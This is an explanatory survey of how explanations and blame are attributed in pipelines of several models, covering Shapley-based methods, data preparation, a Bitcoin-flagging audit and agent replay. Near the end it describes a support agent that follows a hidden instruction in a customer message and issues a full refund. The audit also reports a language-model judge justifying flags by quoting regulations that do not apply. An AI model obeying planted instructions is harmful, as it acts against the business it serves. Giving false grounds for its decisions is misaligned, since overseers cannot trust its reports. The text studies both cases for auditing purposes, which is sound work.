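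The two methods disagree about the bureau that awards 40 and 20 points. The Owen value gives the payment record nothing, because the record doesn't change the decision in any order the method considers. Some of the rescale rule's dependence on boundaries thus reflects a grouping that someone could state and defend, but some of it is error. The Owen value avoids this error, but calculating it requires running many mixtures of the applicant's and the baseline's facts through the whole pipeline. It also requires every input to belong to one group. When two components use the same fact, the rescale rule can add the shares that come back from each.

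The Shapley value of the whole system is better for an applicant who wants to compare how much each of her circumstances mattered, since it doesn't depend on how companies have divided the work. A grouped attribution is better for an engineer who wants to know how much the bank relied on the bureau and what lay behind that reliance. A grouped attribution should state its groups, because a reader who sees only "income: 1/2, history: 1/4" would naturally conclude that income matters twice as much.

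### Tests on images and credit data

Chen and colleagues tested their method on two pipelines that combine different kinds of models. They compared it with LIME, KernelSHAP and IME, which all treat a whole system as one function. KernelSHAP and IME estimate Shapley values by trying a sample of input combinations.

In the image pipeline, a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits turned each picture into a shorter list of numbers. A separate model made of boosted trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it, used that list to decide whether the digit was a zero. It was right 99.8 percent of the time. The researchers explained the outputs for five pictures at a time, using 100 baseline pictures, and repeated this with 20 different sets.

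An ablation test replaces the inputs that an explanation credits most and measures how far the output moves. The test has its own weaknesses, but it can reveal an explanation that picks the wrong inputs. In a test that replaced the top 10 percent of pixels with average values, G-DeepSHAP did better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as IME. It was also about ten times faster than the fastest of the other methods.

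The lending pipeline used real applications for home equity lines of credit (HELOC), which are loans secured against a home. The researchers divided 22 facts about each applicant among three simulated companies. The fraud model received three facts, the credit model received nine, and the bank's model received the other ten along with the first two models' scores. The fraud and bank models were boosted trees, and the credit model was a neural network. The researchers trained the fraud model to predict repayment because the data contained no cases of fraud.

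The bank's model had an ROC AUC of 0.681, meaning it ranked a random applicant who repaid above a random one who didn't about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers explained the model's outputs for 1,000 applicants, comparing each applicant with 100 baseline applicants.

Passing the shares back showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, with older accounts counting in their favour. The credit score relied on the number of months since the applicant's last late payment, with a low number counting in their favour. The credit result looks backwards, because a recent late payment should count against an applicant. One possible reason is that the HELOC data uses negative codes for special cases such as having no late payments, so the lowest values can mean "never". Even a correct attribution can mislead someone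 who doesn't know how the data is coded.

In an ablation test of the five most important facts, G-DeepSHAP was competitive with KernelSHAP and IME and much better than LIME. It was several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME, and about ten times faster than LIME. An exact Shapley value for 22 inputs can require 2²², or about 4.2 million, combinations for each pair of applicant and baseline. Treating the three models separately reduces this to at most 2³ + 2⁹ + 2¹², or 4,616, and faster methods exist for trees and neural networks.

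These results support using the method to find the most important inputs. They are weaker evidence for the exact shares it assigns, because an ablation test mainly checks which inputs rank highest. An explanation could assign a fact a share of 1/4 instead of 1/3 and get the same result. The number of baselines may matter too. This experiment used 100, while Chen and colleagues found elsewhere that 1,000 gave consistent attributions.

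Chen and colleagues recommend the method for finding faults in models and for suggesting scientific ideas to investigate. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest that calculating the Shapley value in full or using models that people can understand directly may be better. Lending is high-stakes, but they argue that neither alternative is feasible when several companies own the models. An approximate explanation may well be better than one that stops at "credit score", provided the bank tells applicants it is approximate.

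### Going back through data preparation

Most pipelines also prepare the data before it reaches any model, for example by grouping ages into ranges. Several recent studies on carrying explanations through mixed pipelines cover these steps.

Models often receive a category as a set of columns, one for each possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. This encoding turned 12 facts about each person into 106 columns in the census data that Patel (2026) used in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Explaining the columns would split the credit for a person's occupation into 15 shares, and the calculation would include imaginary people with two occupations or none. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) avoids this by treating data preparation and the model as one pipeline and dividing the credit among the original facts.

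Credit is easy to divide when a step changes only one fact, because the step's whole share passes back to that fact. Patel proves that KernelSHAP gives the same result whether it explains the step and the model together, or explains the model alone after the step has changed both the applicant's data and the baselines. LIME lacks this property because it fits its weighted sum to the values before the step changes them.

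The step can still change the explanation a great deal. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender that fears its model refused a 30-year-old woman because of her age. The lender keeps the same model but groups ages into "below 50" and "50 and above" before calculating the attribution, and age's share of the attribution shrinks. In real census data, grouping ages into 12 ranges moved age from first to fifth place in the explanation of one person's result. In some cases its rank changed by as many as 20 places.

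If Ann's real application went through with her exact age, the second explanation describes a pipeline that the lender doesn't use. An auditor therefore needs to check that the explained pipeline and the deployed one prepare the data in the same way. Comparing their decisions may not reveal the difference. When Patel grouped ages without retraining the model, the predicted class changed for at most 5.8 percent of 120 people. But for 45 to 94 percent of them, depending on the grouping, the predicted class stayed the same while the KernelSHAP share for age changed by a large amount.

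Patel also shows that some apparent changes are only noise. KernelSHAP and LIME both use random samples, so their shares differ slightly from run to run. The change in age's share was larger than this random variation in all six of Patel's groupings for KernelSHAP, but in only two for LIME. The order of importance hardly changed, whereas Hwang and colleagues found large shifts. Patel studied one model and one feature, so the two studies' results may differ because of the data or how each study represented it.

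Other researchers assign credit to the preparation steps themselves. *Towards Extending XAI for Full Data Science Pipelines* (Geisler and Binnig, 2024) retrains a model with and without a step and compares the LIME explanations. *ShapleyPipe* (Chang, Zheng and Huang, 2025) credits each step for its share of the model's performance, using a form of the Shapley value that accounts for the step's position.

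Attributions to inputs can also expose mistakes in data preparation. Chen and colleagues took a model that predicted deaths from health surveys and changed the recorded weights in two survey rounds from kilograms to pounds. The mistake was hard to see in attributions of the model's predictions. They then added the calculation of the model's error as another stage in the pipeline and attributed that error to the inputs. Weight stood out as a cause of the error for people who had died, but the mistake remained hard to see for those who had survived, because the model treated higher weight as protective and the inflated figures made its correct predictions more confident.

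## From explained cases and parts to claims about the whole system

An attribution explains one output for one applicant. Regulators and engineers usually want to know something more general, such as whether a system ever penalises applicants for their age. They can explain many cases and generalise to the rest, or explain each component and treat those explanations together as an explanation of the system. Either inference can lead to a false conclusion even when every explanation it relies on is true.

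### Choosing which cases to explain

Nobody will read thousands of explanations, so someone has to choose a few. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, proposed an automatic way to choose. Their method explains every case in a collection and records the size of each feature's weight, ignoring whether the feature counted for or against the output. For text, a feature's importance is the square root of the sum of its recorded sizes. The method then looks for a small set of cases with high coverage:

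coverage of a set = total importance of the features that appear in at least one of its explanations.

Suppose income appears in 81 explanations of loan decisions, credit history in 16 and missed payments in 9, always with a weight of 1. Their importances are 9, 4 and 3. If no explanation cites all three, the method first picks an applicant whose explanation cites income and credit history, for a coverage of 13. A second applicant with the same explanation would add nothing, so it next picks one whose explanation cites missed payments, which adds 3. Picking the best case at each step doesn't always find the best set, but it guarantees at least 63 percent of the best possible coverage.

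Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with two models that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The first model was more accurate on held-out posts from the same collection (94.0 percent against 88.6 percent), but the second was more accurate on websites about the two subjects (69.0 percent against 57.3 percent). The first model had relied on accidents of the collection, such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, nearly all of them about atheism. People with no expertise in machine learning read explanations for up to six posts and said which model would do better in the real world. They were generally good at this, and much better when the method chose the posts than when the posts were chosen at random.

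Choosing explanations for coverage is therefore a good way to find problems, but it can't show how common they are. In the loan example, missed payments appear in one of the two chosen explanations but in only nine in the whole collection.

The method can also miss differences that matter in a system of several models. Because it ignores signs, it treats a case where income helped and one where it hurt as duplicates. It also treats two cases as duplicates if their explanations cite the same facts, even when a router sent them to different models. An engineer can avoid the second problem by choosing cases separately for each route.

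### What averages hide

Another approach is to average the explanations. Suppose a feature adds 0.4 to the output in half of all cases and subtracts 0.4 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, even though it changes the output in every case. In a routed system, this could happen because the two halves go to different models.

Analysts often average the sizes of the effects instead, ignoring their signs. This solves one problem and leaves others, as four imaginary features show.

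| Effect of the feature | Average effect | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 in half of cases, −0.4 in the other half | 0 | 0.4 |
| +0.4 in every case | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| +0.4 in 5 percent of cases, 0 in the rest | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| +0.02 in every case | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first two features have the same average size, and the last two match on both averages. According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), practitioners typically discard features with a small average size. This practice would remove the third feature, which could decide the outcome for one person in twenty. The paper's condition for discarding a feature is that it does not influence the output anywhere in the range of the data.

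Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, keep the individual explanations visible by plotting one dot per person for each feature. Each dot shows a SHAP value, which is a Shapley value measured from the model's average output. They plotted these values for a model of the risk of death, using health records from 14,407 people. The plots showed two patterns that an average over everyone would hide. Many medical test results had little effect on the predicted risk for most people but greatly raised it for a few, and the same blood pressure reading, 180, raised the predicted risk by different amounts depending on age.

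The same approach can reveal faults that don't show up in a system's average error. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to predict how long hospital procedures would take, then simulated three years of use. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The model's overall error showed no sign of the swap, but a plot of how much the "room 6" feature contributed to the error changed clearly at that point. A similar plot revealed a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's record system that nobody had noticed.

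Analysts can average within groups when a single average is too coarse and thousands of individual points are too many to read. Lundberg and colleagues grouped people by their explanations, which put together people with similar risks for similar reasons. For a system of several models, an obvious first step is to average separately for each route. Averaging still loses information, however. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that individual attributions carried information about the direction of effects that was lost in the average.

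### What a sample of cases supports

One case can refute a universal claim. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had called a wolf. Before seeing explanations, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing the same photographs with explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No group saw the photographs again without explanations, so some of this change may have come from looking at them twice.

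The explained husky photograph shows that the model does not always rely on the animal, but it does not establish that the model always relies on the background. Better evidence for that came from 60 other photographs, where the model's answers followed the background regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

A random sample can support a claim about how often something happens. Suppose an auditor tests the claim that a long credit history never counts against an applicant by explaining 300 random cases, and she finds no violation. If the true rate of violations is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when r is 1 percent. She can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same bound for any large sample, so a bound of 0.1 percent would require 3,000 cases without a violation.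 A single violation among the 300 would disprove the claim and raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

The bound depends on the explanations being faithful. If they reveal only half of the real violations, the true rate could be about 2 percent. The auditor also has to choose the claim before looking at the sample. If she reads 300 explanations and then writes a rule that fits all of them, she needs new cases to test it.

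The bound also holds only while the inputs stay similar, because the violation rate, like a surrogate's fidelity, depends on the mix of cases. In the routed system described earlier, only about 15 of the 300 cases would go to model B. If none of those 15 showed a violation, B's violation rate could still be as high as about 18 percent. If B's share of cases later rose from 5 to 40 percent, B's violations alone could bring the overall rate to about 7 percent.

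Explanations that hold for every case also tend to be longer. In the original lending system, insufficient income alone settles one applicant's refusal, but all three facts are needed to settle the decision for every applicant. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that such global explanations often include nearly all of a model's inputs, which makes them less informative.

### From explained parts to an explained whole

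Correct explanations of every part of a system do not always combine into a correct explanation of the whole. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a credit score below 640, and an applicant with sufficient income scores 600. The bank correctly says that her score caused the refusal, because it would have approved her with a high enough score. The credit bureau correctly says that a missed payment lowered her score by 30 points. But the missed payment did not cause the refusal, because without it she would have scored 630 and the bank would still have refused her.

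The inference fails because the two explanations concern changes of different sizes. The bank's decision would change if the score rose by at least 40 points, but the missed payment accounts for only 30. If she had scored 615, the same reasoning would have led to a true conclusion. Neither statement gives enough information to tell these cases apart.

Passing attributions back through the models does not remove the problem. Suppose the baseline applicant scores 660, and a short credit history accounts for the other 30 points of the difference. The missed payment and the short history then each get half of the attribution for the refusal. These are the correct Shapley values for the whole system, because either fact alone would bring the score below 640. But a reader could easily take "half" to mean that correcting the payment record would have helped.

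Complete rules are easier to combine than local statements. Anyone who has the bureau's rule for every applicant, the bank's rule for every pair of inputs, and a description of how the two connect can work out every decision.

Approximate rules can also be combined, with some loss of accuracy. If a simplified rule for the bureau is right for 90 percent of applicants, and a simplified rule for the bank is right for 90 percent of the cases that actually reach it, the two together are right for at least 80 percent of applicants. With ten components and ten such rules, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

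### Explaining how the parts combine

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* proposes a remedy based on the principle that "composition itself requires explanation". Its basic unit is an annotation, which identifies part of a model, states a hypothesis about what that part does and gives evidence for it. A leaf annotation explains one part by itself, while a composition annotation explains how already annotated parts work together. The annotations form a tree, and the one at the top covers the whole system from inputs to outputs.

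For the lending system with the cutoff, one leaf annotation could be that a missed payment always lowers the score by 30 points, and another that the bank refuses everyone below 640. The applicant with 600 points needed the composition annotation, which would add that, for applicants with sufficient income, removing a missed payment changes the decision only if their score is at least 610 and below 640.

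There are two main ways to check an annotation. An analytical check derives the claim mathematically, as with the range from 610 to 640, which follows from the two rules. An empirical check runs experiments on the model, for example by removing a part, varying it or replacing it with a simpler equivalent. Experiments work on parts too complicated for a derivation, but they show only that a hypothesis fits the cases tried. The proposal also allows other kinds of evidence if the intended audience accepts them.

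An explanation is complete under this scheme when leaf annotations cover every part and composition annotations cover every combination. If the bureau's score were also an input to a model that sets interest rates, an explanation of the loan decision alone would not cover that second use. The paper treats meeting its criterion as enough to show that a model is explainable, but does not claim that a model must meet it to be explainable.

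A composition annotation can be true but useless. In the paper's example, a model adds up 10,000 weighted features, and the annotation "All 10,000 features add together" is correct but helps nobody understand a prediction. Grouping the features might help, if meaningful groups exist. The boundaries between separately trained models offer a natural first grouping, but there may be no meaningful groups within a component. Even a small network with 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ subsets of connections that someone might try to explain, by the paper's calculation.

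The case study is PREDICT, a model that estimates a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. About a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use it. Its explanation has 12 leaf annotations, one for each factor, and four composition annotations for groups of related factors. A final annotation explains how the groups combine to give the risk. Some factors interact across groups. For example, diabetes roughly doubles the risk at age 40 but raises it by less than half at age 70. The paper handles this by including the effect of age in the annotation for diabetes.

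The finished explanation is complete but not fully sound. In the annotation for smoking, former smokers have a 15 to 25 percent higher risk, but the figures given as evidence show an increase of 8 or 9 percent. Another annotation describes all the demographic effects as statistically significant, but according to the annotation for family history, that effect is not significant in women. The format makes such mistakes easier to find because it puts each claim next to its evidence.

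It is also hard to judge how long this method would take. An AI tool produced the first draft in about 17 minutes, and refining it took roughly two hours, but the paper has the placeholder "[INSERT]" where the number of hours spent on close review should be. PREDICT is a comparatively simple statistical model, so the case study does not test the method on a system of separately trained models.

### When a local explanation is informative

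Even a faithful local explanation may reveal almost nothing about the rest of a system. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) describe this problem mathematically in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with the set of functions that a system might be computing, given what the reader already knows. Seeing one output rules out the functions that give a different output for that input, and seeing the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if the remaining functions form a less complex set than before.

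They measure the complexity of a set by how well its functions can match random labels. Pick n inputs at random, and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then choose the function in the set that best matches those labels. The average quality of this best match is the Rademacher complexity:

Rₙ(F) = average of the largest value of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) over all functions f in F,

where xᵢ is an input and σᵢ its random label. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels perfectly scores 1, and a set containing only one function scores 0.

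The explanation "the system refused you because its output was 'refuse'" is completely faithful but rules out nothing. At the other extreme, if the reader knows that the system computes a weighted sum, the whole function is determined by its output for one case and its gradient, which is how fast the output changes with each input.

Günther and colleagues prove that common explanations fall between these extremes, depending on what the reader already knows.

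| Explanation | Not informative if the system could be | Informative if the reader also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth (differentiable) function | That gradients are limited in size and change gradually |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
| A rule that holds for most similar cases | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
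| One other input with a different decision | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |

The SHAP result is the most surprising, because SHAP values depend on much more than the immediate neighbourhood of a case. The proof uses the fact that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the system's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one value with hers. A tree of unlimited depth can isolate any finite set of other cases in branches narrow enough to avoid all those inputs, so it can match any labels on those cases and still give the applicant the same SHAP values.

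Some explanations establish how a system behaves across a whole region of cases, even when the system could be very complex. One is a rule without exceptions, such as "the system refuses everyone in this income range". Another is a guarantee that no change below a certain size would alter the decision. In practice, tools that look for the smallest change usually find only a nearby case with a different decision, which doesn't show what the system decides for the cases in between.

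The theorems assume exact calculations, and most assume continuous inputs such as income. The original lending system uses three yes-or-no facts, so it is closer to another of the paper's examples, in which the inputs form a known grid and the output is constant within each cell. In that example, SHAP values are informative if every combination of inputs can occur. They can become uninformative if two features always have the same value, because the system's behaviour on combinations that never occur can change the SHAP values without changing any real decision.

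Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing and regulation unless the developer also guarantees that the system is simple or that its explanations are stable around the case. This conclusion is stronger than what the theorems prove. Günther and colleagues also say that if each explanation is uninformative on its own, any number of them together is too. The 300-case bound still holds, because it does not require the reader to know anything about the system's complexity. By their definition, learning the system's decision on one more case is also uninformative if the system could be any tree, yet engineers routinely use decisions on random test cases to estimate a system's accuracy. Random explained cases can similarly show that violations are rare without showing where the remaining ones are.

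The definition also counts any reduction in complexity, however small. Limiting a tree's depth to a thousand levels would make SHAP values informative in principle, but perhaps not usefully so. Günther and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much an explanation reveals.

### Do component boundaries help?

Günther and colleagues do not discuss systems of several models, but judging by their results, knowing only the boundaries between the models probably isn't enough to make explanations informative. One of their theorems concerns generalised additive models, which apply a separate function to each feature and add the results. A reader who knows that a model has this form knows exactly how it is divided, but its SHAP values are still uninformative if each function could be a tree of any depth.

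Boundaries are more useful if each owner also guarantees that its component is simple. Suppose the bureau's model is a decision tree of depth at most three, and the bank's is a tree of depth at most four. The whole system is then equivalent to a tree of depth at most seven, because at most three splits determine the score and at most four more determine the output. Given continuous inputs, the theorem about trees of limited depth should therefore apply to the whole system, even though neither company has revealed its tree.

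Guarantees about how much a component can amplify a change in its input combine less well. If each of ten components in a chain can double a change, the chain can multiply it by as much as 1,024. A bank that uses a score cutoff cannot give such a guarantee, because a difference of one point can change its decision.

But the cutoff does let the bank say, without exception, that it refuses everyone who scores below 640. This rule might be very long if the bank had to write it in terms of the facts behind the score. The rule doesn't describe the bureau's model, so the applicant with 600 points also needs a general statement from the bureau, such as "one missed payment never lowers a score by more than 30 points". She can then correctly conclude that removing the missed payment would not be enough to get her the loan.

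## Which component is responsible for a result

Suppose the bureau has wrongly recorded a missed payment for an applicant with a long credit history, and the bank has mistyped her income as a lower figure. The lending system refuses her (h = 1, p = 0, i = 0), and she needs both corrections to get the loan. If only the bureau corrects its record, its output changes to 1, but the bank still refuses her because of the income figure. If only the bank corrects its figure, the bureau's output is still 0 and she is still refused.

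Correcting either company's mistake alone would not have changed the result. A test that corrects one mistake at a time therefore finds neither company responsible, even though the two mistakes are the only reason for the refusal.

### Sharing responsibility between two mistakes

The Shapley value avoids this result by averaging each correction's credit over the possible orders of the corrections. If the payment correction comes first, the income correction brings the approval and gets all the credit. In the other order, the payment correction gets it. Each mistake therefore gets half the credit.

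One-at-a-time tests can also assign too much blame. A more lenient bank, for example, might approve anyone with either a good bureau output or sufficient income. It would also refuse this applicant, but correcting either mistake alone would lead to approval, so each mistake counts as fully responsible under the test.

| | Strict bank (requires both) | Lenient bank (requires either) |
|---|---|---|
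| Effect of correcting the payment record alone | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of correcting the income alone | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of correcting both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley share of each mistake | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility of each mistake | 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley shares are the same for both banks, even though the applicant has to do twice as much to get a loan from the strict one. The degree of responsibility, in the last row, does distinguish them. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed this measure in 2004. It equals 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this one made a difference. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an 11–0 vote. Five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Unlike the Shapley shares, which would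 be 1/11 each, these numbers don't add up to 1.

The applicant can't tell from either number what to do. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) proposes listing every smallest set of repairs that would turn a failure into a success, within a stated range of possible repairs. The list for the strict bank has one entry containing both corrections, while the list for the lenient bank has two entries with one correction each.

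### Correcting each component of a captioning system

In an experiment on 1,000 photographs, Nushi and colleagues used workers' corrections to measure how much each component limited the image-captioning pipeline. Workers added and removed words in the Visual Detector's output, removed language model captions that were badly written or described implausible scenes, and chose the best of the Caption Reranker's top ten captions. They also rated the final captions.

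| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Caption Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker, and they were wrong.

These gains show where corrections would help, which may not be where the mistakes began. The reranker acts last, so a person choosing among its captions can avoid one that repeats a detector's mistake. The gain of 15.8 points includes such cases. It is also limited, because for 19.2 percent of the photographs most workers found none of the ten captions suitable.

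The figure for the language model is low partly because workers could remove its bad captions but couldn't write better ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a more capable language model would have achieved. Nushi and colleagues conclude that a better detector would need a better language model to go with it.

The word "entanglement" has been used for cases where the components' mistakes are hard to separate. In one image-captioning system, a caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had used the word in an unlikely sentence, and the reranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. All three components contributed to the error, and a better choice by the reranker might have hidden the other two mistakes.

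Some corrections made captions worse, as in the earlier case of the teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers corrected only the activities in the word lists, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, from 57.8 to 57.1 percent. Correcting only the objects raised it to 69.1 percent, a little more than correcting both. The two small differences could be noise in the ratings, but individual captions show how a correction can make a caption worse. Given a correct list of activities, the language model could still produce captions like "A woman holding an office".

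In another photograph, the important object was a guitar, but the system's vocabulary did not include that word. Correcting the components' outputs could not fix the error, because it came from a design choice.

We can't calculate Shapley values from these results, because they require all eight combinations of corrected and uncorrected components, and the published table leaves out the three in which two components are corrected. The gains from correcting each component alone sum to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting all three, so the effects were roughly additive on average. Some photographs may still have needed two corrections together, while for others either one would have been enough.

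### When a better component makes the system worse

When workers corrected an earlier component of the captioning system, the later components stayed the same. Retraining them might not have prevented the harm, since a more accurate upstream model can make a system worse even when the later models are retrained. Wu and colleagues call this a self-defeating improvement and explain it by dividing the system's error into parts.

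Take an upstream model v and a downstream model w, and let L(w, v) be the average error of the two together. L* is the lowest error that any system could achieve. Let w† be the best possible downstream model for this particular v, and let w_H be the best one of the type that engineers have chosen to train, such as a straight-line classifier. Then

L(w, v) − L* = [L(w†, v) − L*] + [L(w_H, v) − L(w†, v)] + [L(w, v) − L(w_H, v)].

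The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is always true. Its use is in separating three ways that a change to v can do harm:

- **Upstream error** (the first bracket) rises if the new v discards something w needs. A model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which would ruin a downstream model that identifies breeds.
- **Approximation error** (the second) rises if v's new output is more accurate but needs a more complicated w than the chosen type allows.
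- **Estimation error** (the third) rises if a suitable w exists within the chosen type, but the training data are too few to find it.

A system with two upstream models has a further source of error, because the downstream model may rely on the two making different mistakes. If an engineer improves one until it gives exactly the same answers as the other, the downstream model loses any information the improved model used to add.

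Wu and colleagues tested this on a system of the kind found in self-driving cars. An upstream model compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts from one image to the other. Nearby points shift more, so the system can use these estimates to build a three-dimensional picture, which separate models use to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the upstream model with one trained to minimise disparity error instead of depth error, and the average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors, using two detector designs, and measured average precision, where higher is better.

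| Detection in three dimensions | Old upstream model | Better upstream model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The last row shows no harm, but the same detector's score on a view from above fell from 50.49 to 48.29.

For cars, the likely cause is upstream error. The new model was better within 20 metres and worse beyond that, and most cars are far away. The average disparity error improved because that average gave more weight to points that matter less to the car detector.

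That explanation doesn't work for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the upstream model had improved. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the noisier data on distant ones seem to have made it harder for them to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new upstream model helped, with Point-RCNN's score rising from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.10 to 46.14.

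The upstream update triggered the decline in pedestrian detection, and a change to the detector's training data reversed the update's effect. An engineer deciding whether to undo the update and one deciding how to benefit from it could reasonably disagree about which component was responsible. The data change was only a partial remedy for Point-RCNN, whose resulting score of 34.20 is about the same as the 34.42 it had before either change.

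### Auditing a language-model pipeline

In pipelines that include a language model, the component that writes the explanation may have had little effect on the decision. Chaughule and colleagues audited a pipeline that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. Two models score each transaction and the wallets linked to it. A language-model agent gathers evidence, and another retrieves regulations that may apply. A third language model, called the judge, gives a verdict and cites the regulations. A gate then cancels the judge's flag if the cited clauses don't support it. Finally, a fixed rule flags the transaction if any linked wallet scores at least 0.90, regardless of the judge's verdict.

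To find each component's contribution, the researchers reran the pipeline with that component replaced by a default, since the remaining components still need some input. The default for a judge is to abstain, for a gate to let everything through, and for a rule to never flag anything. They fixed these defaults before calculating each component's credit, which is its Shapley value for the event that the pipeline flags a case.

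A component's credit can be negative. Suppose the judge flags a case, the gate cancels the flag, and the wallet rule doesn't apply. If we add the judge first, the flag appears (+1), and adding the gate removes it (−1). If we add the gate first, neither step changes anything. Averaged over the two orders, the judge's credit is +1/2 and the gate's is −1/2. This assumes that a removed gate lets every flag through. If it rejected every flag instead, both would get zero. The replacement for a removed component therefore has to be specified, like the baseline for an attribution.

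Of the 120 cases in the audit, 80 were legitimate transactions. The other 40 involved wallets linked to illicit activity, but only 8 of those transactions were themselves illicit.

| Cases | Wallet rule | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 legitimate transactions | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 with linked wallets | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The pipeline flagged a case with probability 0.587, and the wallet rule accounted for about 94 percent of that probability. The judge contributed only false alarms, most of which the gate cancelled. But the wallet rule's large share doesn't show that its flags were correct. In a separate set of cases, the wallet rule produced all 30 of the pipeline's flags, which fell on 12 of 26 illicit transactions and 18 of 48 legitimate ones.

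In an earlier run, the judge appeared completely inactive because the server was cutting off long prompts without warning. In a controlled rerun with a short prompt limit, the judge gave no verdict in 70 percent of cases, and the gate's credit changed from negative to positive. An auditor who missed that setting would have drawn false conclusions about both the judge and the gate.

The audit also tested how the transaction score affected the judge's verdicts by changing only the score shown to the judge and keeping the evidence the same. On real transactions, the version of the judge used in the pipeline always flagged the case when the score was 0.90 and never when it was 0.10. Yet changing the score shown to the judge moved the pipeline's final flag rate by at most about 4 percentage points, because the gate cancelled nearly all the resulting flags. So although the score controlled the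 judge, it would be false to conclude that the score controlled the final flags through the judge, because the judge decided very little.

The judge was not independent of the score, even though the score was hidden from it, because the agent that gathered the evidence had seen the score. This affected details such as how many wallets the agent looked up. A simple classifier using only such details could rank a high-score case above a low-score one about 80 percent of the time.

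The judge's written reasons would not have revealed any of this. In another test, the researchers replaced the relevant regulations with ones that didn't apply. The judge still flagged 90 percent of the cases that broke the rules, and in 50 of its 123 flags in this test, it quoted an inapplicable regulation word for word as the basis. The quotations passed the pipeline's check, which confirmed only that the text existed. An analyst who took such a justification as the reason for a flag would be explaining the system by one model, although a fixed rule made most of the decisions.

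Two published systems showed a similar pattern in smaller tests. One, RiskTagger, uses a language model to grade how suspicious a cryptocurrency address is. When the researchers added high-risk tags to the input, the grade changed for 21 of 40 addresses, but the final label changed for at most one in each group of 20, because the code turns every grade into the same label.

Chaughule and colleagues studied only one pipeline in depth, and its main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Larger models did better when the evidence was easy to read. But on the real transactions, whose features are anonymous, all four models tested followed the score when given the pipeline's own prompt. The credits also leave out the influence of the agent that gathered the evidence, because the researchers had the evidence gathered once and then held it fixed.

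The audit's measures can differ for good reasons. In a variant of the pipeline, the wallet rule could also clear a flag if all the linked wallets had low scores. In some cases the gate had already cancelled the judge's flag, so the rule had nothing to clear. Its degree of responsibility was zero, but its Shapley credit was −1/6, because in one of the six possible orders the rule comes after the judge and before the gate, and clears the flag itself. An auditor asking what happened in this case should use the degree of responsibility, but an engineer thinking of removing the gate would learn more from the Shapley credit.

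### Rerunning the steps of an agent

Agents make many decisions in a row, and each one depends on what came before. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call carries out the harmful action, but the mistake was the earlier decision to refund the order.

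Shah's method returns to a selected step, keeps everything before it, and reruns the same model from there. The model's output is partly random, so the method repeats this many times and records how often the run still ends badly.

Rerunning an early step also reruns all the later ones. Suppose the agent makes the wrong refund decision 30 percent of the time, and looking up the order has no effect on that decision. The agent made the wrong decision in the failed run.

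| Rerun from | Share of reruns that end badly |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 30% |
| Deciding on the refund | 30% |
| Issuing the refund | 100% |

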